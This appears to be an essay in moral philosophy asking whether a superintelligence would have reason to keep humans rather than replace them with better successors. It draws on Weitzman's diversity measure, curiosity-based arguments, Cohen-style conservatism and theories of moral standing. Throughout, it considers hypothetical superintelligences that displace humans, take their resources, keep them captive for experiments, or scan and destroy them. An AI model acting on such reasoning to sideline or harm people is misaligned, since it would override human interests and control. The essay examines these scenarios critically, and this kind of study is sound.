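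A small share of a much larger total might still be plenty. The Sun gives off more than ten trillion times as much energy as people use. If successors could capture all of it, even the share in the last row would come to over a hundred thousand times our present consumption. The danger would be greatest early on, when humans and successors were competing for the same power stations.

Nothing in Aquinas or Leibniz helps us choose a curve, and other curves give very different answers. With cube roots instead of square roots, a single kind of successor yielding 1,000 per unit would leave humans 9 per cent rather than 1. With logarithms, humans and one kind of successor would get equal shares however efficient the successors became. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the absence of any kind would be infinitely bad, whether that kind had been lost or had never existed.

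The result also depends on whether we count the dead. Around thirteen people have died for every person now alive, so suppose that 1,300 humans had already lived before anyone divided the 100 units, each with an excellence of 10. If the value of humanity is the square root of its total excellence across all of history, 100 more humans would add only 4.3. Ten successors would add 24.5, and the mixture would add 19.5. It would then be best to give humans nothing, even though they still yield more excellence per unit than successors do. Someone who wants variety to protect living people has to apply the rule to each period separately.

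### Which differences count

Adding up values kind by kind is easy to exploit. A superintelligence could paint its successors a hundred different colours and count them as a hundred kinds, which would reduce the human share without making the world much more varied.

The American economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure in 1992 that prevents this. It uses the distances between kinds, such as the genetic distances between living species. Adding a kind to a collection raises the collection's diversity by the distance between the new kind and its closest existing member. (If the total depends on the order in which we add the kinds, Weitzman takes the order that gives the highest total.) Suppose that three designs of successor are at a distance of 1 from each other and 50 from humans. If a single kind has a diversity of zero, the three designs together have a diversity of 2, and adding humans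 raises it to 52. Adding another design that differs only in its paint would raise it by 1 at most.

Inventing stranger successors does not reduce what humans contribute. If a superintelligence created a mind at a distance of 200 from everything else, it would add 200 to the total, but losing humans would still subtract 50. Our contribution falls only if something very like us exists. If an AI that had learned from human writing were at a distance of 2 from humans, losing us would subtract only 2. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in such systems found the resemblance comforting, but on Weitzman's measure it means that less variety would be lost if humans disappeared.

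Weitzman also considered which species to save when there is not enough money to save them all, which he called the Noah's Ark problem. He ranked each species by adding its distinctness to any other value it has, multiplying by how much protection would raise its chance of survival, and dividing by the cost of protection. If humans have a distinctness of 50 and no other value, and spending 1,000 units would raise their chance of survival from zero to 90 per cent, they score 0.045. If a new mind has a distinctness of 200 and no other value, and spending 500 units would be certain to create it, it scores 0.4. A superintelligence using this ranking would build the new mind first and keep humans only if it could afford both.

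This approach gives some reason to keep more than a token population, since a larger one is less likely to die out in an epidemic. But once the population is reasonably safe, more people add almost nothing. Weitzman compared species to libraries whose collections partly overlap, so losing one library means losing only the books that no other library has. If successors had already copied most of the information humans carry, they would lose little by letting humans die out.

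### Musk's curious machine

Elon Musk hopes a superintelligence would keep us because it wanted to learn about us. In an April 2023 television interview, he said that an AI whose aim was to understand the universe would probably not wipe us out, "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Man of Many). He called his planned AI TruthGPT, according to eNCA's *Musk says he is out to create 'truth-seeking' AI*. By July he had a company, xAI, and was saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his explanation that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars, and that anyone who tries to program morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use.

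Musk compared the machine's attitude to our wish to protect chimpanzees. The comparison is not very reassuring. People do protect chimpanzees, and some scientists have spent their lives studying them, but there are far fewer wild chimpanzees than a century ago because other people wanted their forests.

The machine's reason for wanting the truth matters. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post on Musk's plan, distinguishes people who want truths because they are useful from people who value them for other reasons, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. A system that wanted truths only for their usefulness would study humans until it could predict them well enough for its purposes, and then stop. If knowledge is good in itself, a superintelligence that acted on this would be more like the child.

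Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop an influential kind of neural network, also expects machines to find us interesting, at least at first. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs would be fascinated by humans until they understood life and civilisation. In the long run they would be more interested in other AIs and would move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He made the same prediction in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, adding that anyone loses interest in things they understand. He doesn't think this would be dangerous, because people are much cleverer than frogs and there are still plenty of frogs. But he accepts that people have exterminated many species by accident, so the AIs' loss of interest would not protect us much if we were in their way.

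The boredom follows from how Schmidhuber defines curiosity in his research. Roughly, a curious system gets a reward whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. If a system needs 1,000 digits to record a day in a village, it might need only 700 once it finds that the shops open at nine and that people greet their neighbours, so its reward is 300. The next improvement saves 10 digits, and after that there is nothing left to find. A list of 1,000 coin tosses gives no reward, because the system can't find a shorter way to record it.

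This definition answers one of Scott Alexander's objections in the Astral Codex Ten post, that a machine might define curiosity by complexity and replace humans with random noise. Schmidhuber's machine would get bored with noise immediately. But it would also get bored with anything it fully understood, so its curiosity would protect humans only while we kept surprising it.

### More interesting uses for our atoms

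Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would value fascination. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that chess programs win without feeling determined, and they expect an AI to investigate the world without feeling curious. A system that acted on the moral truth that knowledge is good might not need to feel curious, but their other objection still applies to it. They argue that even if humans are interesting, there will always be more interesting things to do with our matter and energy. A superintelligence that wanted minds to study could build some, and for almost any set of interests, the most fascinating possible minds would not be human.

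Alexander makes the same objection with more colourful examples. After a thousand years of studying happy humans, a curious machine might prefer the idea of intelligent lizard-people, and it might eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

*AI Needs Us?*, another forum post, argues for keeping humans as a source of data. A superintelligence might try to rely on a statistical model of humanity instead, but such models can miss rare events and unusual individuals, which sometimes matter most in a complex system. If it destroyed us, it would have nothing to check the model against. This seems right, since nobody could have predicted Ramanujan from the average clerk in Madras. But the argument shows only that humans would remain worth studying. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that something else would be worth studying more, and a superintelligence with limited resources might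 replace us with it.

How much more interesting a superintelligence found the alternatives to humans would depend on what it already knew. It would know a lot about any mind it had designed, whereas humans came out of a long history it had no part in. Humans would also be its only example of a technological species that evolved, which could make them valuable if it expected to meet another. A superintelligence that valued discovery might therefore use a small share of its resources to keep humans for quite a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this arrangement is fragile, because it would end as soon as the superintelligence thought of a better experiment.

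Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that a superintelligence that cared above all about truth would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This argument considers humans only as a means of discovery. A perfectionist who thinks knowledge is good in whoever has it would also value what humans learn for themselves, including things that successors already know, which could give her another reason to keep humans. But she would have to compare this with what successors could learn using the same resources.

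### Free humans, captives or records

Even a lasting interest in humans might not be good for us. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them. He adds that scientists have sometimes kept colonies of very happy rats, but once they had seen what happened, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

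Studying animals in captivity can give a false picture of how they live in the wild. For decades, many people believed that a wolf pack has an "alpha" that fights its way to the top, an idea that came largely from watching unrelated wolves in enclosures. Biologists who followed wild packs found that most are families led by the parents. A superintelligence that wanted to know how humans live when nobody interferes would have to leave some of them alone. It might also have to hide, since people would probably behave differently if they knew a superior being was watching.

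But humans who were left alone would not necessarily live well. An observer can learn a great deal about people from wars and famines, and a naturalist studying a herd does not usually rescue the injured calves. Observation is also a poor way to identify causes. Human history has happened only once, so testing whether printing caused the Reformation would require rerunning history without printing presses. A system that cared only about discovery would have reasons to keep some humans free and to experiment on others.

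Keeping records would take far fewer resources than either. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve our brains, or store a file of how our atoms were arranged, and occasionally run copies of us under controlled conditions. They can imagine it selling such a file to distant aliens. Alexander expects a maximally curious machine to scan everyone, vaporise the originals and use the scans for simulations, most of them crude. To study traffic, it could use something like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about driving.

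The best argument for keeping humans themselves, rather than a summary of them, is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Victorian collectors gathered birds' eggs because they liked them. In the 1960s, biologists measured the shells in old collections and found that eggshells had become thinner after farmers began using the pesticide DDT, a use the collectors could not have foreseen. A superintelligence that kept only a summary of humanity might make similar discoveries impossible. Still, the biologists needed only preserved shells, not living birds, so the example supports keeping very complete records at least as much as it supports keeping humans.

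A superintelligence that wanted to read the novels people have not written yet would not find them in its records of what people have done. It could try to predict them from those records, which might work well for an author whose books are all alike. For a more original author, it might need a simulation detailed enough to have her ideas and to change its mind about the ending. Such a simulation would be very like a novelist, so the superintelligence would still be keeping a human captive.

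## Do existing humans and their heritage have value that a better replacement would not restore?

A superintelligence that kept humans for variety or study would be keeping us as examples, and one good example can usually replace another. People seldom treat what they love as replaceable. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, describe a family whose old dog, Jessie, is slow with arthritis. A friend offers them a puppy that would be cuter and better at playing with the children. Most of us think they should keep Jessie, even if the puppy would make a better pet. If so, an existing thing can have a claim to be kept even when a better replacement is available, and the same might be true of humans.

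### Cohen's conservatism

Value conservatism is the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something better could replace it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this view by describing two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it, and adds a third idea.

The first is to value something as the particular thing it is. Suppose Michelangelo could carve an Eve better than his *David*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its rare material. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would tell him to do it. On Cohen's view, someone who gives that advice treats the statue as a mere container for beauty and fails to value the statue itself.

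The second is to value something because of its relation to you. Cohen valued his old, dingy pencil eraser because it was his, though he didn't think it was a particularly good one. He would have hated to lose it, even if he could have replaced it with another of exactly the same shape and colour.

The third idea is that we should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to our purposes. Pugh and colleagues quote a scenario that Cohen calls ghastly, in which a man has been replacing defective parts of his body, including bits of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, until much of him is artificial.

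Cohen applied these ideas to human nature. He would not want genetic engineering to remove all our bad traits, partly because they help make us the particular creatures we cherish. He thought there was reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain form of value, and that we have an additional reason to preserve them, "which is that they are us".

Defenders of human nature often struggle to explain why traits that evolution happened to give us should be specially valuable. Cohen doesn't need to claim that they are. As Pugh and colleagues point out, if our nature had been very different, that nature would have been the one worth preserving. A conservative can therefore deny being a speciesist, because she would have sided with the successors if they had been here first and someone had proposed replacing them with humans.

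### Which of these reasons could apply to a machine?

Cohen had a reason to keep his eraser, but a stranger had no reason to care about it, except that losing it would upset Cohen. In the same way, "they are us" is a reason for humans to care about humanity. A superintelligence that had learned from human writing might feel some loyalty to us, as a former student may feel toward a school. But a machine with no such ties would not be mistaken about value if it felt no loyalty.

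The value of a particular thing does not depend on who is considering it. If *David* gives everyone a reason to leave it alone, existing humans may give a superintelligence a similar reason, whatever the superintelligence's history. However, this reason covers only what already exists, which excludes both a child who might be born in 2090 and a successor who might be built then. Pugh and colleagues raise this difficulty about enhancing future people, and conclude that the argument applies to future people only if we can make sense of humanity as an existing thing.

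Whether a bias towards existing valuable things favours humans also depends on timing. If a superintelligence first used spare resources to create successors and only later had to choose between them and us, both would already exist, so the bias would favour neither.

The idea that some things should be accepted as given seems well suited to a superintelligence, which might be able to remake almost everything. But Cohen thought that accepting nothing as given conflicts with the value of things and with our own spiritual requirements, and a machine may have no such requirements. Even if treating the whole world as raw material is a fault in any agent, that doesn't determine what the agent should leave alone, because a lifeless planet is as much a given as we are.

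### How much better is too much better?

Cohen held that we should not replace a valuable thing "even (within limits) by something more valuable", in a passage that Sass quotes in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*. The limits matter here because Cohen allows that if a replacement is good enough, we may have to choose it and lament what we lose. He also thought that justice always outweighs this conservative bias.

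He declined to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about an early version of the essay, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. Such modesty is sensible when deciding whether to modernise an Oxford college, but less helpful when the proposed replacement might be thousands of times better.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests modelling the bias as a multiplier. A conservative might count a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, while someone who counted it as three times as valuable would be an indefensible extremist. In the example with 100 units of resource, humans have an excellence of 10 and successors 60, so the total rule favours humans if each successor needs more than 6 units. With a bias of 1.2, each human counts as 12 and that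 threshold falls to 5 units. With a bias of 3, it falls to 2. If successors yielded 1,000 points of excellence per unit, the rule would favour humans only with a bias above 100.

So a moderate bias in favor of existing value would protect us from being replaced by moderately better successors, but not by much better ones. A conservative could instead hold that no gain would justify certain losses. Cohen did not make this claim about value, and it sounds more like a claim that people have rights.

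### Why should existing things come first?

Cohen's bias also needs an explanation, and Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three that philosophers have offered.

Nebel calls Cohen's view existential conservatism, because it applies to any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but denies that this gives us a reason to favour the ones we already have. Suppose you treasure a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it but acquire another of her dresses that is just as valuable. You may not have much to regret, even though you never valued either dress merely as a means.

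Existential conservatism also seems to protect the wrong things, since we have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever or to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one. Nor does it give us a reason to restore what we have lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, starts hosting children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the new All Souls has some value, existential conservatism gives us a reason to preserve it rather than bring back the old one. Similarly, once successors had replaced humanity, a superintelligence that could bring humans back at the successors' expense would have a conservative reason not to.

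O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's examples do not favour conservatism over more standard theories of value, but that another case may. Quigley summarises this case as a comparison of two histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed and ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both, but only the first history contains an act of destruction. If you prefer the second, your preference seems purely conservative.

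Someone might prefer the second history simply because they want the thing around. O'Brien's case can rule this out by stipulating that the thing exists throughout your life in both histories. Quigley accepts the point but notes how abstract the case has become. Cohen thought that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, but someone indifferent between the two histories would not seem insane. The case may well reveal a real reason, but that reason looks weak, and a superintelligence would need a strong one to give up a much better world.

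The second explanation, which Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism, comes from the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this view, valuing something partly means being attached to it. We can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, so we cannot yet be attached to a replacement that does not exist. Nebel objects that this explanation does not cover great works of art nobody has noticed or wildernesses nobody has seen. It may not cover humans either, because Scheffler thinks we have no general obligation to care about every valuable thing. A superintelligence that did not care about us would therefore have no reason of this kind to keep us.

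Nebel's own proposal is that we have reason to preserve anything that is worth caring about for its own sake and for which continuing to exist is good, whether or not we are attached to it. People are the clearest example. If you die tomorrow, you lose the good life you would have had, whereas a successor who is never created loses nothing, since on a view many philosophers accept, it cannot be better for someone to exist than never to have existed. A superintelligence therefore has a reason to keep you alive for your sake, but no matching reason to create the successor for the successor's sake.

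This is the most useful of the three explanations for anyone who wants to protect living humans from a machine with no ties to them. But it gives no reason to have human children either, since they too would lose nothing by never existing. If the present generation had no children and died of old age, nobody would have lost a life they already had. The objection would therefore not apply to the peaceful extinction that Shiller recommends, unless humanity or its traditions can themselves do well or badly. Nebel tentatively favors a broad view of this kind, on which ending a friendship is bad for the friendship and bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem.

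### Putting history into the total

One can defend existing things without any conservative principle. Sass points out that someone who always wants the best outcome can count a thing's history as part of its final value. The odd traditions of All Souls, for instance, may be good in themselves because of their history and may also keep up morale. The owners of a historic building that is a fire hazard can add the value of its history and beauty to whatever tourists gain from it, then compare the total with the value of a safer modern building.

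A superintelligence could accept this and still maximise value. In the example with 100 units, giving each human two extra points for history would have the same effect as a bias of 1.2. It would also have the same weakness, because a large enough advantage would outweigh it.

Sass doubts that this captures everything. Suppose an old building and a proposed office block have exactly equal value once we count history, beauty, rent and everything else. Many people would regret destroying the old building more than never putting up the new one. If that is a reason to keep the old building when the values are equal, we should presumably still keep it when the office block is better by a thousandth of a unit. The consequentialist can reply that anyone who feels this way is giving the old building a slightly higher value. Sass sides with the conservative, and suggests that the extra reason to keep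 the building comes from respect for a cultural and historical heritage, or from the virtue of being rightly connected to it.

The suggestion about respect could apply to a machine, since a visitor can respect a temple without sharing its religion. The suggestion about virtue is harder to apply to a machine. A good person may have reason to stay in touch with her own heritage, but it isn't clear that a superintelligence would be a worse agent for lacking a close connection to human heritage.

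### Attachment and the charge of bias

Cohen openly called his attitude a bias, and a critic may fault it for being one, since people overrate what they are used to. Shiller also treats loyalty to humanity as a bias. A machine without this bias would seem to have no more reason to imitate it than to imitate our fear of spiders.

Quigley accepts that conservatism comes from human psychology and tries to justify it on that basis. We become attached to the familiar homes, cars and people in our lives, and breaking these attachments hurts. That hurt gives others a reason to spare the things we are attached to. An adult who sees no charm in a child's battered toy still has a reason not to throw it away. In the same way, human attachments could give a superintelligence a reason to spare what we are attached to, even if it had no attachments of its own.

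Quigley uses Cohen's idea of accepting the given to answer the objection that, if attachments matter because losing things hurts, it might be better to get rid of them. Someone who was always ready to leave a spouse for a person with slightly better versions of the same qualities would probably not be happy, however often the exchange succeeded. We therefore have reason to keep some tendency to become attached, even if we could train ourselves out of it. This is a good answer to the charge that human conservatism is irrational, but it does not imply that a machine should become conservative unless the machine would also be discontented without attachments.

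Quigley ultimately sees no conflict between this kind of conservatism and maximising value, because a maximiser can count broken attachments as a loss. But this protects humanity only as long as enough people mind its replacement, and attachments change. A patient superintelligence might let each generation grow up a little fonder of humanity's successors and a little less concerned about human descendants, until ending the human line would hurt nobody. Attachment would then give the superintelligence no reason to hold back.

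The account can even support creating successors. Quigley thinks that if someone has spent years designing a dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly superior one she had never thought about. An engineer who had spent years imagining a particular artificial mind might be attached to it in the same way. Most successionists probably have no such attachment, because their hopes are too vague and it is hard to be familiar with kinds of value that nobody has yet imagined.

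### Properties that nothing new can have

In *Irreplaceable Value*, Bradford (2024) explains irreplaceability without relying on anyone's attachments. Bradford imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel and the best living artists fill a new chapel with even more impressive work. The amount of artistic value in the world might recover completely, but we would still have reason to mourn the loss.

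She explains that no new object can have the property of having been painted by Michelangelo. Almost everything has some property of this kind, including a dirty penny with its own pattern of scratches. A thing has irreplaceable value only if such properties are central to what makes it good. The grime on a two-hundred-year-old Shaker chair helps give it a patina, and newer grime would make the patina fake. The dust in a sunset cloud also has a history, but other dust would have made the sunset just as beautiful.

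Irreplaceable value in this sense gives everyone a reason to preserve whatever has it, so a superintelligence would have this reason even without any ties to us. But the reason can be outweighed. Bradford thinks you should let a demon destroy a mediocre Thomas Kinkade painting if saving it meant living on thin gruel for the rest of your life, though saving Monet's *Water Lilies* might be worth it.

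The reason also gets stronger as fewer such things remain. About 650 Stradivarius instruments survive, and musicians take them on planes and in taxis. If only one were left, Bradford might take a bullet for it. In another paper, *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford denies that being unique would make the last violin more valuable. If it did, we would have some reason to smash all the others. Rarity makes it more important to preserve what is left, but it doesn't add to the value of the world.

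She draws the relation as a curve that looks like 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of things that share the property. If the curve applied to human beings, rarity would add very little value to each of eight billion people and a great deal to the last survivor. A superintelligence might then let the human population fall a long way before it became seriously concerned.

But Bradford thinks people need a separate account. A person's irreplaceable value seems to be the same as anyone else's and to belong to her simply because she is a person. It is usually thought to come from consciousness or rational autonomy. Bradford concludes that people probably have a different and perhaps more important kind of irreplaceable value, which she leaves for later work. Conscious or autonomous successors might have it too.

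Bradford's theory fits our heritage better than it fits us, but it has an odd result. While humans exist, new paintings can have the property of having been painted by a human. After the last human died, no new painting could have it, so every good painting we left behind would become irreplaceable in one more way. Bradford can deny that this would be an improvement, because on her view irreplaceability does not make the world better and gives no reason to create more irreplaceable things. But then it also gives a superintelligence no reason to let humans go on painting. It would be a reason to protect the existing paintings, while any reason to keep human painters would have to come from the value of their work or their lives.

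### Minds that cannot be copied

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that he never wanted to frame pictures he had made with AI, however good they were, because he could always get a thousand more by refreshing the page. He contrasts this with a human artist, who has one life and commits herself to particular works. He suggests that our frailty and mortality may remain special after machines have surpassed us in everything else. In his poem *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, he imagines machines that outrank us in every way except those that nobody can rank.

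Whether a replacement could restore the value of an existing human may depend on physics. If what makes you who you are is the pattern of your neurons and their connections, a good enough scanner could copy it. But if a true copy would have to reproduce your brain down to its molecules, copying you might be impossible because of the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which says that no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Aaronson doesn't claim to know which view is right. He proposes teaching AI systems a kind of religion whose first commandment would be to protect creative and intelligent minds that cannot be copied, because such minds get only one chance.

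Aaronson admits that being uncopyable is no defence against a machine that doesn't care. A superintelligence that acted on moral truths would care if being uncopyable mattered, but it is doubtful that it matters by itself. Commenting on the post *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Vanessa Kosoy finds it odd to connect human specialness with being uncopyable. The no-cloning theorem applies just as much to an unknown quantum state in a cup of coffee, and nobody values the coffee for that reason. If a mind already matters, being uncopyable makes its loss permanent, which is a good reason to take more care.

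This is not a reason to prefer humans to every kind of successor. Aaronson mentions a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, that powerful AIs should run on noisy analog hardware so that they could not easily copy themselves. Successors built this way might also have only one chance.

### What would have to survive for humanity to survive?

Most of these arguments protect individual people or objects, but Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends humanity as a whole. Frick's reason for preventing extinction is that humanity has final value, rather than that we should maximise the number of happy lives. On this view, the proper response to humanity's value is to sustain humanity into the future. You can cherish something without wanting more of it, so the view does not imply that we should have as many children as possible.

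Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds it unclear whether Frick means that each human has final value or that humanity does. If each human does, we could cherish every living human and still let the species end, just as we can respect the Great Sphinx without wanting more Sphinxes. If humanity does, we need to know what humanity is and what it would take to continue it, since humanity is like a forest, which disappears unless new trees grow.

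She considers several definitions and tests them on imagined futures. The table shows whether humanity survives on each.

| Imagined future | Humanity is the species | Humanity is human abilities, culture and flourishing | Humanity is human bodies with those abilities, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man and one woman survive but cannot rebuild the population | Yes | No | No |
| A virus removes everyone's ability to reason | Yes | No | No |
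| Everyone lives a wretched life | Yes | No | No |
| Uploaded minds or AIs flourish and continue our culture, with no humans left | No | Yes | No |

The second definition is the natural one for a perfectionist. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick finds humanity special because of its capacities for language, rational thought and morality, its art and science, and its sense of history. Successors could presumably have all of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that began on Earth, and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord would include any new moral agents we gave rise to. Under such definitions, replacing every human being might not end humanity.

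Finneron-Burns prefers the third definition and concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for us to go extinct. She explains why bodies matter using a distinction from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots make the discoveries, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This is close to Cohen's "they are us". A superintelligence without that kinship could agree that humanity had ended and see no reason to mind.

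Humanity might also be a continuing history. Frick imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, with no knowledge that anyone came before them. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Cohen's conservatism applies well to a history, because a history exists now and outlives the people who take part in it, as All Souls outlives its fellows. A history also gives us a reason to have new generations, which Nebel's concern for existing people did not, because it continues only if somebody carries it on.

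A successor could continue human history. A family's history can continue through adopted children, and ours might continue through machines that grew up with our languages, learned our mathematics and thought of our past as theirs. Successors that knew nothing of us would begin a new history, however intelligent they were. A superintelligence that valued our history would therefore have a reason to prefer successors that continued it, even if the others were somewhat more capable. It would not follow that humans should give way to either kind, since families usually adopt without giving up the children they already have.

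### Changing humans in order to preserve them

Transformed humans might carry on more of what we are than separate machines could. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain the college it is, though not necessarily unchanged. The college has installed plumbing and electricity over the centuries without ceasing to be All Souls. Pugh and colleagues contrast these changes with putting up a modern glass tower in the middle of the main quad, which might be beautiful but would spoil the place.

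They apply this to human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs or other technology to improve people beyond ordinary good health. In one example, Edward takes drugs that extend his life by 30 years and prevent his mind and body from declining with age. He becomes unusual, but the drugs preserve abilities he already has. In another, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is destroying his marriage. Cohen might have defended that trait, but Charles gives it up to save a relationship he values much more.

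Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement and may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features. They also note that average IQ scores have risen over the past few generations, that people have become less violent over history, and that hardly anyone regrets either change.

A conservative superintelligence might therefore help people become healthier, wiser and less expensive to support, which would reduce the advantage of replacing them. But many small changes, each respecting what was there before, might together produce a being with no recognisable human feature. Cohen's man with the artificial parts may already be far along in this process. Someone who values our continuing history could accept the result if each stage remembered and cared about the one before, but those who value human nature as it is now would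 have to object at some point, though it would be hard to say exactly where.

### Archives and living traditions

A superintelligence that wanted to preserve our heritage might try to do so without us. It could keep every book, painting and recording in perfect condition for far longer than human curators would. Sass thinks that historically significant things matter because they put us in touch with a heritage. Picasso's *Guernica* puts people in touch with his genius in a way that a reproduction doesn't, so the superintelligence would need to keep originals as well as digital copies. These objects can put someone in touch with the past only if someone is there to experience them, but that could be our successors.

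Much of human heritage consists of practices that people pass on, rather than objects. Carpenters rebuild the Ise shrine in Japan every twenty years, so its timber is never very old. The shrine is ancient because each generation of carpenters has learned the work from the one before. A superintelligence could store perfect plans of the building and a film of every joint, but if nobody built the shrine again, the tradition would end.

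Successors could learn some traditions as apprentices do. A machine that studied with human mathematicians might continue their work, and one that loved string quartets might write more of them. Other traditions depend on facts about human life. People cook because they get hungry, sing lullabies because babies won't sleep, and hold funerals because people they love die. A successor that never ate could follow a recipe perfectly, but this would be closer to historical re-enactment than to making dinner. Preserving these traditions as more than performances requires enough living people to form families and communities.

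This reason to keep humans does not assume that human bodies are better than any others. But Cohen's limits apply to it, and a superintelligence might think that lullabies matter little compared with a vast increase in knowledge. It might also think that it could postpone the choice by storing human embryos with the archive, using our resources for something else, and restarting humanity later.

The revival of Hebrew suggests that this could partly work. For well over a thousand years almost nobody grew up speaking the language, and now millions of people do. But Jews had gone on praying, studying and writing letters in Hebrew throughout that time, and the parents who first raised their children in it had learned it from other people. Children raised by machines from stored embryos would have no older humans to learn from. They might build a good society out of what they read about us, and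 a conservative might be glad of it, but it would not bring back the people who died because the superintelligence took their resources.

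## If superior beings rank higher, may they displace the humans who exist?

Whether a superintelligence could justify taking what living people need depends partly on those people's moral standing, or moral status, which is how much their interests count for their own sake. Suppose an elderly bus driver and a brilliant chemist arrive at a hospital with equally painful burns. A perfectionist may think the chemist's life contains more excellence, but a nurse would be wrong to treat the chemist first for that reason, because the driver's pain matters just as much. Most philosophers think the two have the same moral standing, whatever they have achieved.

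A being can also have a stronger claim because it has more to gain, even if its moral status is no higher. If a drug would give one patient forty more years and another patient four, many doctors would give it to the first, though they think both patients matter equally. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish these two grounds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They think individual digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources because of superhuman moral status, or because they could benefit more from what they received. Mass-produced minds might also have a very strong claim collectively, even if none of them was individually remarkable.

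Equal standing would therefore not guarantee humans an equal share. Suppose each kilowatt-hour of electricity adds 1 point to a human's well-being and 50 points to a successor's. Someone who weighted every point equally and wanted the highest total would give all the electricity to the successor.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might come to count for more than we do.

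The most obvious way for a successor to outrank humans is to have much more of whatever gives humans their standing. Utilitarians usually think this is the capacity for pleasure and pain, Kantians think it is reason, and others think it is the capacity to flourish in friendship, work and play. A successor might exceed us in any of these by as much as we exceed dogs. But we don't think that people who feel far more joy and misery than others matter more. Schwitzgebel suggests that all three theories probably need a threshold above which everyone has equal standing. If so, successors might be our equals, however far above the threshold they were.

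This threshold reply might fail for a being that had so much more of the relevant capacity that it differed from us in kind. A superior being might also have equal standing in principle but deserve greater weight in practice. Utilitarians treat humans and mice this way when they give equal weight to equal interests but save the human over the mouse because the human's experiences are richer.

A successor might also have higher standing than humans because it had a capacity we lack altogether, and perhaps couldn't understand. Sea turtles, for comparison, can feel pain but can't think about ethical norms, which may be why we give them some moral consideration but less than we give people. A philosopher who thinks standing depends only on pleasure and pain can deny that a further capacity would raise a successor's standing, but this is harder to deny for someone who thinks standing has several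 sources, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had all of them. However, humans could not check whether a successor had such a capacity, so any being that wanted our land could claim to have it.

The last route depends on how we count persons. Schwitzgebel likes the principle that each person counts once, but an artificial person might be able to split into a hundred copies and later merge again. He calls such a being a "fission-fusion monster", and in *New in Draft* he pairs it with the more familiar "utility monster", which benefits enormously from harming others. Suppose 100 humans and one fission-fusion monster share 200 kilowatt-hours equally. As a single person, it receives about 2. If it splits into 100 copies just before the distribution, the copies together receive 100, half the supply.

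Counting every copy of the monster would reward it for splitting, but counting them all as one would be unfair if they went on to live separate lives. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no correct number, and that we might count the monster differently for different purposes. The monster would not need to be superior to humans in any other way, so treating everyone above some level as equal would not solve this problem. We would also need rules about who may create new claimants and whose share should support them.

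### Is there a ceiling on moral standing?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends the threshold reply. In his view, persons have their high standing because they can give and respond to reasons, and so can hold one another accountable. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) quotes his argument that strengthening these capacities would presumably produce "an enhanced person", not a new kind of being with a higher status. We already know people who reason much better than we do, and we aren't tempted to give them extra votes.

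It is also easier to see why being able to respond to reasons should matter than why being better at it should. You can simply drive a stray sheep out of your garden, but you should at least ask a stranger to leave and explain why. You would owe a successor the same courtesy. It might understand your explanation faster, but it is hard to think of anything more you would owe it for that.

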